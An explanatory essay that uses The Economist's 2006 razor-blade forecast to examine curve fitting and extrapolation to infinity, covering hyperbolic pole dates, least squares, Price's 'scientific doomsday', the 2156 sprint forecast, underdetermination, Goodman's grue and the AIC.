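# Extrapolating Trends to Infinity: The Razor-Blade Joke and the Limits of Curve Fitting

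## The razor-blade forecast and the growth curves behind it

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster finds a formula that closely fits figures from past years and then applies it to future years. Demographers have done this with world population, economists with output, and more recently researchers with the abilities of AI systems. Most formulas give a larger number at a later date. A few give a date at which the number becomes infinite, and forecasters who use those formulas often call that date a "singularity". One much-repeated joke about such forecasts involves razors.

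On 16 March 2006 The Economist ran a short article on shaving technology, "The cutting edge", which extrapolated the number of blades on a razor. Gillette had just brought out a five-bladed razor, which gave the magazine five data points. In the passage reprinted in Improbable Research's *Infinitesimal razor blades* (2006), the magazine conceded that five points are too few to determine which curve the trend follows, but it offered two candidates. Under a "power law", the 14-bladed razor would arrive in 2100. But the latest launches had come so close together that the curve might be a hyperbola, in which case shavers could expect blade "hyperdrive" within a few years, according to Consumerist's *Gillette Razor Blade Hyperdrive* (2006).

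The article doesn't say when the number of blades becomes infinite, but retellings have supplied their own dates. In *Waiting for the razor-blade singularity*, Rayner (2011) says the hyperbola reaches a singularity by 2015. *Where is the Power?* (2006), a blog post from the same month as the article, puts a 16-blade razor at around 2012 on the same curve.

### The five launches

| Blades | Year | Razor | Maker | Years since the last step |
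|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1903 | first Gillette safety razor | Gillette | – |
| 2 | 1971 | Trac II | Gillette | 68 |
| 3 | 1998 | Mach3 | Gillette | 27 |
| 4 | 2003 | Quattro | Schick | 5 |
| 5 | 2006 | Fusion | Gillette | 3 |

Sources support all five dates. Four are in Gillette's company history, *The Safety Razor Evolution*. For the fifth, Pope (2003) reported in *Blade wars pit rival companies in messy patent suit over razors* that Schick had unveiled the Quattro in August 2003 and would start selling it the next month. The only disagreement is over the Trac II, which a second Gillette timeline, *A Perspective on Precision*, dates to 1972.

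The series counts blades rather than cutting edges, so the 1903 blade, which had two edges, counts as one. Between 1971 and 1998 Gillette introduced a pivoting head, a lubricating strip and spring-mounted blades. None of these changed the number of blades, so the series shows no progress in shaving for those 27 years. It tracks only one feature on which rival firms chose to compete. Pope describes Gillette suing Schick within hours of the Quattro's announcement, arguing that a four-blade razor would not work well without the blade geometry Gillette had developed for its three-blade razor. Less than three years later, Gillette was selling a five-blade razor.

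Comedians had been extrapolating the same series for decades by simply adding a blade. The Independent recalled that the first broadcast of the American comedy show Saturday Night Live included a mock advertisement for a three-blade razor, when real ones had two. Gizmodo's *Moore's Law for Razor Blades* noted that the satirical newspaper The Onion described a five-blade razor the year before Gillette announced one. Real razors have since reached both of those blade counts, but not the 16 blades in a comedy sketch quoted in *Where is the Power?*

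### Razors after 2006

The predicted runaway growth in blade counts did not happen. Dorco, a South Korean company then little known in the West, raised the count from five to seven. In February 2012, Pace Shave began selling Dorco's razors online to Americans, including the Pace 6 Plus, which it billed as the first six-blade system with a built-in trimmer (Pace Shave, 2012). *Dorco® USA Releases Pace 7 for Men* (2015) announced a seven-blade razor in October 2015. The increase seems to have ended there. Dorco lists the six-blade and seven-blade razors among its world firsts, but no eight-blade razor.

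Dorco's next premium razor, the SLEEK, had fewer blades. It went on sale in South Korea in November 2024 and has six, according to Dorco's *Sharper, Sleeker, Smarter* (2025). By April 2026, Dorco (2026) was calling it the company's flagship. Gillette's GilletteLabs cartridge has five blades and a trimmer on the back. BIC launched a new five-blade razor in February 2026 (BIC, 2026), and Gillette brought out a two-blade razor for body hair that April. The leading razors of 2026 therefore have five or six blades, twenty years after the Fusion.

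The sales pitch changed as well. In 2012 Pace Shave was still telling customers that tests proved more blades gave a closer shave. The SLEEK's launch announcement emphasizes thinner blades, a patented coating and a better lubricating strip, and mentions the number of blades only in a list of features. Customers may have tired of extra blades. Rayner complained as early as 2011 that shaving with five took too long.

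Of the two curves in The Economist, the hyperbola failed, but the power law, surprisingly, still fits reasonably well. A straight line from five blades in 2006 to 14 in 2100 passes just under seven in 2026, and a curve that bends upward between the same two points would be somewhat lower. The highest count so far is seven. This is weak support, since the record dates from 2015 and the flagship razors have fewer blades, but the 2100 forecast has not been refuted yet. If the count stays where it is, the better description will be the one *Where is the Power?* suggested at the time, an S-shaped curve that flattens at some natural limit, though the post added that no one could predict that limit.

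### Five growth curves

People who repeated the joke were imprecise about which curve they meant. Gizmodo and Rayner both called it a Moore's law for razors, after the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every couple of years. *Where is the Power?* described the hyperbola as a steeper version of the "power curve" of microchips. But doubling at fixed intervals is exponential growth, not a power law or a hyperbola. Of these three curves, only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

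In the formulas below, y is the quantity, t is time, and the other letters are constants that a forecaster adjusts to fit the data. The doubling time is how long y takes to become twice as large.

| Curve | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | lengthens as y grows |
| Power law | y = a·t^k | lengthens in proportion to t |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(rt) | fixed |
| Hyperbolic | y = C/(t₀ − t) | shrinks to zero as t approaches t₀ |
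| Logistic | y = K/(1 + A·e^(−rt)) | almost fixed at first, then lengthens; no doubling above K/2 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. A power law raises the time elapsed since a chosen starting date to a fixed power k, so the choice of date affects the curve. With k = 2, doubling the elapsed time quadruples the quantity. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling, K. Hyperbolic growth divides a constant by the time left until a date t₀, so the result grows without limit as that date approaches.

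Numbers make the differences easier to see. The five curves in the next table all start at 1 in year 0 and all stand at 4 in year 30. (The power law is a square, with its clock starting 30 years before year 0. The exponential doubles every 15 years, the hyperbola is 40/(40 − t), and the logistic curve has its ceiling at 8.)

| Year | Linear | Power law | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
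| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 3 | 2.78 | 2.52 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 35 | 4.5 | 4.69 | 5.04 | 8 | 4.64 |
| 39 | 4.9 | 5.29 | 6.06 | 40 | 5.14 |
| 40 | 5 | 5.44 | 6.35 | infinite | 5.25 |
| 60 | 7 | 9 | 16 | (−2) | 7 |

For the first 30 years, the hyperbola is the lowest of the five curves or level with the others, but at year 40 it has no finite value.

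An exponential never reaches infinity in finite time because its doubling time is constant. A quantity growing at rate r doubles over a period T when e^(rT) = 2, which gives T = ln 2/r, or roughly 0.69/r. T depends on neither the quantity y nor the time t, so any finite stretch of time holds only finitely many doublings. The exponential in the table reaches 1,024 in year 150 and a 302-digit number, still finite, in year 15,000.

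The hyperbola's denominator is the time remaining, and y doubles when the denominator halves, so the doubling time at any moment is half the time remaining. In the table, the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, then 5, then 2.5. The sequence contains infinitely many doublings, which together take exactly 40 years. The growth rate, meaning the yearly increase as a fraction of y, is 1/(t₀ − t), or y/C, so the quantity grows faster in percentage terms as it gets larger.

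On a hyperbola, razors reach N blades at the date t₀ − C/N, so the wait between a razor with N blades and one with N + 1 is C/(N(N + 1)). If C is 40 years, the first four waits are 20, 6.7, 3.3 and 2 years, and infinitely many more blades are added in the eight years after the five-blade razor. The real waits of 68, 27, 5 and 3 years also shrink, but in different proportions.

The date t₀ is called the *pole date* because mathematicians call a point where a function goes to infinity in this way a pole. A model whose value goes to infinity at a definite date has a *finite-time singularity*. This is a property of the equation and not by itself a claim about the world. In the last row of the table, which falls after the pole date, the formula gives minus two blades. Its values are also unrealistic just before the pole date, passing 1,000 blades about two weeks before it and a million about 21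 minutes before it. Improbable Research remarked that ever more blades on a razor would have to be ever thinner, like the slices in a first calculus lesson, and a steel blade can only be so thin. If a quantity cannot be infinite, its growth must depart from the curve before the pole date, however well the two agreed until then.

The wider term *superexponential growth* covers any growth whose growth rate keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is one kind, but other kinds have no pole. The function e^(t²) has a growth rate of 2t, which rises without limit, so its doubling time shrinks toward zero, but its value is finite at every date. Showing that a quantity is growing faster than exponentially therefore doesn't show that its curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

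### Fitting a curve by least squares

The usual way to choose the constants in a formula is the method of least squares. The forecaster picks a type of curve, measures how far a trial version of it misses each data point, squares the misses (so that misses above and below cannot cancel out, and large ones weigh more), and adds them up. The best fit is the version with the smallest total. Suppose the data are 1, 2 and 4, in years 0, 20 and 30. The straight line from the table, 1 + 0.1t, gives 1, 3 and 4. It misses only the middle point, by 1, so its total is 1. The line 0.79 + 0.093t misses all three points, by about 0.21, 0.64 and 0.43, but its total is only 0.64, the lowest of any straight line. The hyperbola 40/(40 − t) goes through all three points exactly, so its total is zero. The adjustable constants of a hyperbola are C and t₀, so fitting one produces a pole date, t₀, just as fitting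 a straight line produces a slope. The computation returns a best t₀ even if the process behind the data is not hyperbolic.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

Futurists use the same word differently. Their *technological singularity* is a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that people living before it cannot foresee what comes after. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term with a 1993 essay about the arrival of intelligence greater than human. In a 2005 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would occur in 2045. This kind of singularity does not require any quantity to become infinite. Kurzweil's argument rests mainly on exponential growth, and he wrote that the growth rates would be very large but finite.

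One singularity is a feature of certain equations, and the other is a supposed period of history when change becomes too fast to foresee. Forecasts move from the first to the second partly because the two share a name, and partly because combining them gives a dated prediction of something that might conceivably happen. A hyperbola fitted to past data gives a date, sometimes a very exact one (a 1960 forecast had world population becoming infinite on a particular Friday in November 2026), but the event it predicts is impossible. Change too fast to foresee is at least conceivable, but the claim that it will happen doesn't include a date.

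The step has some justification. If some broad measure of technology followed a hyperbola, then shortly before the pole it would be doubling every month, then every week, and people would have good reason to call that change too fast to foresee. But this requires growth to stay on the curve until very near the pole, where the curve is least believable. It also requires a quantity that matters, because a razor with a thousand blades would leave the rest of life much the same.

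Rayner jokingly moves from razor blades to the technological singularity in a few lines. He wonders whether the blade count might be another sign of the singularity, suggests checking with Kurzweil, and then credits The Economist with a hyperbola that reaches "the singularity" by 2015. The joke works because "the singularity" there could equally mean a razor with infinitely many blades or the end of history as people have known it.

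## What an absurd extrapolation can and cannot prove

People who repeat the razor joke against a forecast of runaway growth may be making either of two arguments. Each is a *reductio*, which refutes a premise or method by deriving an absurd result from it. The two are easy to confuse, but they start from different premises and prove different things.

The parity argument puts the forecast on a level with the razors:

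- A1. The only support for the forecast is that a curve fits the past data well.
- A2. A curve of the same kind fits the number of blades on a razor just as well.
- A3. The razor forecast is false.
- A4. So a good fit is not enough, and the forecast lacks adequate support.

The impossibility argument does without razors:

- B1. If the quantity stayed on the fitted curve, it would be infinite at the pole date.
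- B2. The quantity cannot be infinite.
- B3. So it will leave the curve before the pole date.

(Any other impossible value, such as a negative length, works as well as infinity here.)

Both arguments are valid, but their conclusions are modest. If the parity argument succeeds, the forecaster has given no good reason to believe the forecast, though it may still come true. The impossibility argument shows only that the quantity will leave the curve at some point. That could happen next year or a week before the pole date, at a level that hardly matters or at one that transforms the world. Neither argument shows that the growth will stop soon, which is what people who tell the joke often want to conclude.

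### Good fits to silly forecasts

The purest example of the parity argument is *Extrapolating*, a strip in the webcomic xkcd. A man with a chart points out to a bride that she had no husbands yesterday and has one today, so by late next month she will have more than four dozen. The arithmetic is correct, since at one new husband a day she passes four dozen in 48 days. The fit is also perfect, because a straight line can go exactly through any two points, but the same line gives an impossible value of minus one husband for the day before yesterday. Nobody needs statistics to reject the forecast, because everybody knows what a wedding is and that people don't usually have one every day.

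Razors are a slightly harder case, with five points instead of two. A hyperbola becomes a straight line if you plot 1 divided by the number of blades against the date, so least squares can fit it directly. The best line through the five launches accounts for 99 percent of the variation in those fractions. It reaches zero, meaning infinitely many blades, in 2037. That is much later than the 2015 in Rayner's retelling, because the line also has to fit the slow decades before 1998. The curve predicts about 12 blades in 2026, but the record is seven. So A2 and A3 both hold up, although a 99 percent fit is unimpressive with only five points.

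Readers of The Economist could laugh at the forecast in March 2006, without waiting to see the razors of 2026, because they knew something about steel and faces. The joke relies on this kind of knowledge, which the five data points don't contain. A critic who uses the joke against another trend needs to ask whether anybody knows as much about that trend.

### Ends without dates

Mark Twain, a former river pilot, told a joke of this kind in *Life on the Mississippi* (1883). The lower Mississippi winds in loops, and it sometimes shortens itself by breaking through the narrow neck of one. Twain calculated that these cut-offs had shortened the river between Cairo, Illinois, and New Orleans from 1,215 miles to 973 in 176 years, an average of 1.375 miles a year. He concluded that a million years ago the river must have been more than 1.3 million miles long and stuck out over the Gulf of Mexico,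 and that in another 742 years it would be a mile and three-quarters long, and Cairo and New Orleans would share a mayor. His arithmetic is slightly off, since at 1.375 miles a year the length would reach zero after 708 years and be minus 47 miles after 742.

Twain was making the parity argument when he mocked scientists who infer the remote past or the far future from a short record. His numbers also support an impossibility argument. A river between two towns must be at least as long as the straight line between them, here about 490 miles, which is a tighter limit than zero. At Twain's rate the river would reach that length in roughly 350 years, so the shortening has to slow down or stop before then, though it could have stopped as early as the year after the book came out.

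To say more, one has to know how the river works. Twain describes the current carving its banks into ever deeper curves, which lengthens the river, but his tally includes only the cut-offs, which shorten it. Someone who took account of both might expect the length to fluctuate around some typical value, with no long-run trend. Nobody could get that forecast from the absurdity of a river with negative length.

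Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, made the impossibility argument seriously. A June 1963 review of *Little Science, Big Science* in the New York Review of Books reported that science, by almost any measure, had doubled every 10 or 15 years for nearly three centuries. Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes* gives Price's conclusion that science, which had grown by five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), could not grow by another two. If it did, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog, and research would cost twice as much money as there was. Price put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away.

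Price's two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, which takes 6.6 doublings, or between 66 and 100 years. In 1963 research took about 2 percent of American national product and about 2 percent of the labor force. Multiplying by 100 gives a research budget of twice the national product, as Price wrote. It also gives two scientists for every worker, so Price exaggerated by including children and dogs. Both calculations treat the economy and the population as constant, which makes the predicted date of doomsday somewhat too early.

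Price meant this absurdity as a warning, as Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had meant the infinite population in *Doomsday* (1960). Price concluded only that growth would have to bend into an S-shaped curve. At the bend, it might swing wildly up and down, or a change in conditions might start a fresh period of growth from the old ceiling. Price only guessed at the timing, writing in a passage quoted in The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth* that the slowdown had "perhaps" already set in.

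Whether that guess was right depends on what one counts. The physicist David Goodstein thought it was right. In a 1994 talk, *The Big Crunch*, he extended Price's line for scientific journals to a million by the year 2000 and compared that with the roughly 40,000 that existed. This overstates the shortfall, since Price had plotted every journal ever founded, including those that had closed. American physics doctorates are clearer evidence. Universities awarded about 10 a year in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970, and the number was still around 1,000 when Goodstein spoke.

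The number of scientific papers, by contrast, kept growing. Wagner and Kim, in an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, found publications still apparently on an exponential curve, contrary to Price's prediction. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, put the doubling time of the literature at 12 years. If that rate held from 1963 to 2021, the literature grew about 28-fold. This doesn't refute Price's argument, which concerned a hundredfold increase in scientists, not papers. But in 1963 the argument applied equally well to a series whose growth would end in seven years and to one that would keep growing for more than half a century.

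### Sprint times in 2156 and 2636

A short exchange in the journal Nature in 2004 shows how much an absurd extrapolation can weaken a published forecast. It began with *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, in which Tatem, Guerra, Atkinson and colleagues (2004) plotted a century of winning times in the Olympic 100 meters and fitted one straight line to the men's times and another to the women's. The lines accounted for 79 and 88 percent of the variation, and more complicated curves did not fit significantly better. The women's line was steeper. If both trends continued, the women's winner would be faster than the men's for the first time at the 2156 Games, in 8.079 seconds against 8.098. The 95 percent confidence interval for the crossing ran from 2064 to 2788.

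The journal then printed a letter by Kenneth Rice, *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap* (Rice, 2004). Rice pointed out that the authors had overlooked a far more interesting race in about 2636, when, by their own analysis, "times of less than zero seconds will be recorded". He added that they had some 600 years to prepare for the challenges this would pose for timekeeping and the teaching of basic statistics.

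Rice's date is correct. The published forecasts for 2008 and 2156 determine both lines. The women's time falls by 0.0168 seconds a year and the men's by 0.0110. The table extends the lines and adds the actual winning times for two later Games.

| Year | Women's line (s) | Women's winner (s) | Men's line (s) | Men's winner (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 776 BC | 57 | – | 40 | – |
| 2008 | 10.57 | 10.78 | 9.73 | 9.69 |
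| 2024 | 10.30 | 10.72 | 9.55 | 9.79 |
| 2156 | 8.079 | – | 8.098 | – |
| 2636 | 0 | – | 2.8 | – |
| 2890 | −4.3 | – | 0 | – |

The top row comes from an idea in *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a case study on Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading statistics. If the lines can be extended forward, they should also extend backward, and at the first ancient Olympics the men's winner would have covered 100 meters at a brisk walk. Extending them forward gives absurd results even within the confidence interval for when women catch up with men. At the far end of that interval, in 2788, the men's time would be down to 1.1 seconds, which is about 320 kilometers an hour.

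Rice's race resembles the razor joke because its speeds have a pole. Speed is distance divided by time, so when the time falls in a straight line toward zero, the speed follows a hyperbola. For the women it is about 5,940/(2636 − t) meters per second, where t is the year, so the speed becomes infinite in 2636. The negative times after that date correspond to the negative blade counts beyond the pole of a razor curve. A straight line fitted to the times therefore produces a pole in speed, but a straight line fitted to the speeds of the same races does not. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, notes that forecasters have used both methods. The physiologists Brian Whipp and Susan Ward, writing in Nature in 1992, had speed rising linearly, while Tatem and colleagues later had time falling linearly. The two measures cannot both change at a steady rate, so the forecasts contradict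 each other.

As an impossibility argument, the letter proves that women's times will leave their line before 2636. It has no bearing on the 2156 result, where the predicted times are still positive. The letter is stronger as a parity argument, because the same two fitted lines give both results. Anyone who accepts the 2156 result but rejects the 2636 one needs a reason why the lines should hold for 152 years but not for 632, and the goodness of the fit cannot be that reason. The paper mentions that some people expect the gap to keep shrinking because only a minority of the world's women have had a chance to compete, which is a possible reason. But this expectation played no part in the calculation, so it could not show how far the lines should run.

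Tatem came closest to defending the paper before the letter appeared, in HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters -- Maybe* (2004). Tatem, who disclaimed any expertise in sports science, said the group had been estimating the burden of malaria in Kenya when the talk turned to the Olympics. Even then, Tatem was wary of the prediction, partly because the rules of athletics keep changing. *Calling Bullshit*, whose authors knew some of the group by reputation, suggests that the whole paper was a deadpan joke about extrapolation. Rohrer treats it as a serious claim based on cherry-picked data, since it used one race every four years when world records were available. The HealthDay interview fits a lighthearted side project better than a hoax or a biased study, though the paper itself is written in a very serious tone.

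The lines predicted well at first. Their margins for 2008 were 0.23 seconds for the women and 0.14 for the men, and the Beijing results, which The Conversation compared with the predictions, fell within both. *Calling Bullshit* refitted the lines after three more Games. The men's line hardly changed, but the women's flattened enough to delay the predicted crossing by eighty-some years, to around 2240. In 2024 the women's winner was 0.42 seconds slower than the 2004 line predicted and the men's winner was 0.24 seconds slower, both misses larger than the margins given for 2008.

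Other evidence against the crossing was already available in 2004. Across the Olympic running events, Rohrer puts the average gap between men's and women's world records at 10.2 percent in January 1990 and 11.2 percent in January 2024. The gap had almost stopped narrowing in the 1980s. In the marathon, for example, the women's record improved very fast while women were gaining opportunities to race, then slowed abruptly. Whipp and Ward predicted that women would draw level with men in the marathon by 1998, but they didn't. The 2156 forecast therefore looks wrong on the evidence of records and physiology, whereas Rice's letter showed only that the paper had given no good reason to believe it.

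### What forecasters can answer

Many forecasters would reject A1 because they have a mechanism that explains the trend as well as a curve that fits it. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the example of an epidemic. If forecasters know how fast a disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can still catch it, they have reasons to expect a certain curve, and the razor-blade joke is not a counterexample to their reasoning.

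Price's exponential had a mechanism too. Goodstein points out that it takes scientists to train scientists, so the number of new ones is proportional to the number already there, which produces exponential growth. An American research professor trained about 15 PhDs over a career. But once the number of professorships stops growing, only one of the 15 can become a professor at a research university. This mechanism explains the doubling and shows what would end it, which a curve fitted to the journal counts cannot do. But a mechanism supports a forecast only while the conditions it needs last, so the forecaster must also argue that they will. Sometimes very little knowledge is enough to improve on a curve fitted to the data alone. Calling Bullshit observes that someone who knows almost nothing about sprinting can still insist on a curve that never goes below zero.

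The forecaster may also reject A2 because five razors are hardly comparable with a long and careful record. This objection has limited force, since Tatem and colleagues had a century of races, and Price's series covered nearly 300 years and five orders of magnitude. A long record is good evidence that whatever drives the growth has survived many changes in the world, so a sudden stop next year is less likely. It is weaker evidence about levels far outside the record, where new obstacles can appear, such as a shortage of people to become scientists.

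The razor-blade joke uses a trend chosen because its extrapolation is absurd. Suppose that of 100 closely fitting trends, 90 continue for another decade. A humorist will pick the silliest of the 10 that fail, just as a 2026 satire of AI forecasts extrapolated the number of applicants to a training program. One failure is enough to refute the rule that a good fit guarantees a good forecast, however it was found. But it can't show that such forecasts usually fail. To show that, one would have to choose the trends before knowing how they turned out, then count the failures.

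An absurd extrapolation can show that a trend must end without showing that the end is near. Many trends could have been ridiculed this way when they had decades left to run. Price's calculation would have been just as absurd in 1863. Journals grew about tenfold every 50 years, so by that measure science was a hundredth of its 1963 size, and doomsday was about 200 years away instead of 100. Anyone who heard the argument in 1863 and concluded that science was about to stop growing would have missed a hundredfold increase. Astral Codex Ten complains that it is easy to mock people who extrapolate too far, and gives examples of official forecasters who kept expecting a trend to flatten when it didn't.

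A forecaster can accept that a curve eventually gives impossible values and still use it for short-term forecasts. The men's sprint line reaches zero in 2890, but it came within 0.04 seconds of the 2008 result. The razor hyperbola, fitted to the five launches up to 2006, gives a six-blade razor in 2015 and a seven-blade one in 2018, and both went on sale about three years earlier. But the eight-blade razor it gives for 2020, 17 years before the pole, never came. Someone who forecasts a singularity cannot defend the forecast by pointing to the curve's usefulness over the next ten years, because the forecast depends on how the quantity behaves near the pole.

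## Why a good fit does not single out a curve

The hyperbola that puts infinitely many blades in 2037 is one of several curves that run close to the five razor launches. Another is N = 60/(2018 − t), where N is the number of blades and t is the year. It gives exactly 3, 4 and 5 blades for the launches of 1998, 2003 and 2006, but it fits the older razors less well, giving half a blade in 1903. A similar curve with an added constant, N = 1 + 36/(2015 − t), stays within a third of a blade of every launch. The best-fitting straight line through the logarithms of the blade counts gives an exponential that doubles every 49 years.

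| Year | Actual blades | 60/(2018 − t) | 1 + 36/(2015 − t) | 133.6/(2037.2 − t) | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 1971 | 2 | 1.28 | 1.82 | 2.02 | 2.42 |
| 1998 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.12 | 3.41 | 3.54 |
| 2003 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
| 2006 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.28 | 3.97 |
| Sum of squared misses | – | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 1.58 |
| Pole date | – | 2018 | 2015 | 2037 | none |

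The dates at which the three hyperbolas reach infinity span 22 years. The exponential never reaches infinity and gives about 15 blades in 2100, close to the 14 from The Economist's power law. The curve that fits best reaches infinity in 2015.

The forecast also depends on how the forecaster measures error. The 2037 pole comes from fitting a straight line to the fractions 1/N. On that scale, mistaking one blade for two is an error of 0.5, but mistaking four for five is an error of only 0.05, so the early razors largely determine the line. If the forecaster applies least squares to the blade counts themselves, an error of one blade counts equally in every year. The best hyperbola of the same type for the same data is then 94.9/(2026 − t), which puts the pole 11 years earlier. Fitting the exponential to the counts instead of their logarithms also changes its forecast, to about 33 blades in 2100.

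### How far one launch date can move the pole

Two data points are enough to determine a hyperbola of the form C/(t₀ − t). Suppose a razor has N₁ blades in year t₁ and N₂ blades in year t₂. On the curve, the number of blades times the years remaining always equals C, so

N₁(t₀ − t₁) = N₂(t₀ − t₂).

Solving for the pole date gives

t₀ = (N₂t₂ − N₁t₁)/(N₂ − N₁).

For the four-blade razor of 2003 and the five-blade razor of 2006, that is 5 × 2006 − 4 × 2003, or 2018.

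But the Fusion, Gillette's five-blade razor, has two plausible dates. Gizmodo wrote in 2006 that Gillette had announced it the year before, while Rayner gives 2006 as its release date. Both can be right, since companies announce razors before they sell them. Using 2005 instead of 2006 in the formula moves the pole five years earlier, from 2018 to 2013.

In the formula, shifting t₂ by a year shifts t₀ by N₂/(N₂ − N₁) years, which is five for razors with four and five blades, and would be 11 for razors with 10 and 11. Even rounding the release dates to whole years distorts the result. The Quattro, Schick's four-blade razor, went on sale in September 2003, and the Fusion in the first weeks of 2006. Using those dates instead of whole years gives a pole between the start of 2015 and the spring of 2016.

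The date of the pole is steadier when the data points are further apart. A hyperbola through the one-blade razor of 1903 and the five-blade Fusion of 2006 has its pole in late 2031, and moving the Fusion to 2005 shifts the pole by only a year and a quarter. With a line fitted to all five values of 1/N, the same change shifts the pole by less than half a year. But that fit is steadier because it gives little weight to the recent launches, which are the ones that made people think of a hyperbola.

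If razors followed one hyperbola of this form, every pair of neighboring launches would give roughly the same pole date. The four pairs give 2039, 2052, 2018 and 2018. A forecaster in 1998 would have predicted infinitely many blades in 2052, and five years later would have changed the date to 2018. The agreement between the last two pairs depends on which date is used for the Fusion.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

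For the straight line through 1/N, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the pole date runs from about 2028 to 2050. The calculation assumes that there is a true straight line and that the launches scatter around it at random. If forecasters repeated the calculation on many such data sets, 95 percent of their intervals would contain the year in which the true line reaches zero.

So the interval covers uncertainty about where the line lies, but not about whether a line is the right model. The poles in 2015, 2018 and 2026 all fall outside it, though those three hyperbolas fit the blade counts about as well as the one with its pole in 2037, or better. The exponential has no pole at all. A forecaster who reports "2037, give or take a decade" is therefore giving the margin of error for one curve, which a reader may easily mistake for the margin of error of the forecast.

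Longer records have the same problem. In a general version of the hyperbola, the quantity is proportional to 1/(t₀ − t)^k, where t₀ − t is the time remaining. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration of the 1960 population forecast, lets readers adjust both constants and suggests that a pole in 2100 with k = 1.17 also gives a "reasonably nice fit". That is a judgment by eye, and the fit might look worse by least squares. Still, a change in one constant can partly offset a change in the other. As k grows and t₀ moves later in proportion, the curve approaches an ordinary exponential, which has no pole. If a small k and a very large k fit the data about equally well, the data cannot be used to determine whether there is a pole at all.

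### Infinitely many perfect fits

None of the curves so far goes through all five launches exactly, but a polynomial with terms up to t⁴ can. It has five adjustable constants, enough to go through any five points with different dates. Fitted to the razor launches, it gives minus 11 blades in 1923, about 26 in 2026 and more than 800 in 2100.

There are infinitely many others. Take the product

Q(t) = (t − 1903)(t − 1971)(t − 1998)(t − 2003)(t − 2006).

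Q is zero in every launch year because one of its factors is zero, so adding any multiple of Q to the polynomial keeps the perfect fit. Q is about 87 million in 2026, so a forecaster can choose a multiple that makes the curve give 7 blades that year, or 70, or none. Adding Q(t)/(D − t) instead also keeps the perfect fit but makes the curve go to infinity at date D, which can be any date after 2006, such as next year or the year 3000. Without that term, the curve stays finite at every date.

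Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence does not determine which theory is right. Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because with a thousand launches Q would need a thousand factors, but the trick would still work. More data do rule out particular curves, including most of those anyone had proposed, but infinitely many always remain, and their predictions differ as widely as before.

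Nobody would take the curve with minus 11 blades seriously, but the five launches don't rule it out, and it is hard to say what does.

### Grue

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the difficulty arises even without numbers. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before a certain date, and all of them were green. Goodman calls a thing *grue* if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald the gemologist examined is therefore grue as well as green. If these emeralds support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, they equally support the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. But an emerald first examined after that date would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

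An obvious objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. Goodman answered that this depends on the language one starts with. The word "bleen" applies to blue things examined before the date and to green things not examined before it. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, and would object that "green" was the word with a date in its definition. The two languages are symmetrical, so no rule about the form of the words can separate the good predicate from the bad one.

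Goodman asked which regularities people may *project*, or extend from examined cases to new ones. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men are. Goodman proposed that people should prefer *entrenched* terms, those already used in many past projections, such as "green" rather than "grue".

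This is hard to fault as a description of what people do, but it is less helpful to a forecaster because it does not show that projections in familiar terms come true more often. Goodman did not think anyone could show that and, like David Hume, held that inference from past to future has no deeper justification. But an entrenched vocabulary can suit one subject and mislead in another, and growth curves have several. Economists routinely project constant percentage growth, and epidemiologists S-shaped curves.

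A grue-like curve can also be drawn for razors. It follows 1 + 36/(2015 − t) up to 2006 and stays at five blades after that. In March 2006 it fitted the data exactly as well as the smooth hyperbola, but most people would have called it contrived because it has a date built into it. It has still been the better forecast, since it is only two blades short of the record, while the hyperbola reached infinity in 2015. A designer who knew how much room a razor head has might have preferred the contrived curve from the start.

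### Simplicity as a guard against overfitting

Scientists usually answer that one should choose the simplest curve that fits reasonably well. In an influential 1994 paper, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that this is more than a matter of taste. Measurements normally contain random errors as well as any pattern the scientist is looking for. A curve with many adjustable constants can bend to follow the errors, which will be different in new measurements, so a very close fit can make predictions worse. Statisticians call this *overfitting*.

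Forster and Sober relied on a result by the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who had worked out how large the allowance for overfitting should be. Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

L is the likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) of the data according to the best-fitting curve of a given type, and k is the number of constants estimated from the data. A lower AIC is better, so an additional constant improves the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than one. Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, explain why the AIC penalizes additional constants. Under certain conditions, ln L minus k equals, on average, the log-likelihood that the fitted curve would achieve on a fresh set of data from the same process. Subtracting k corrects for testing the curve on the same data used to fit it.

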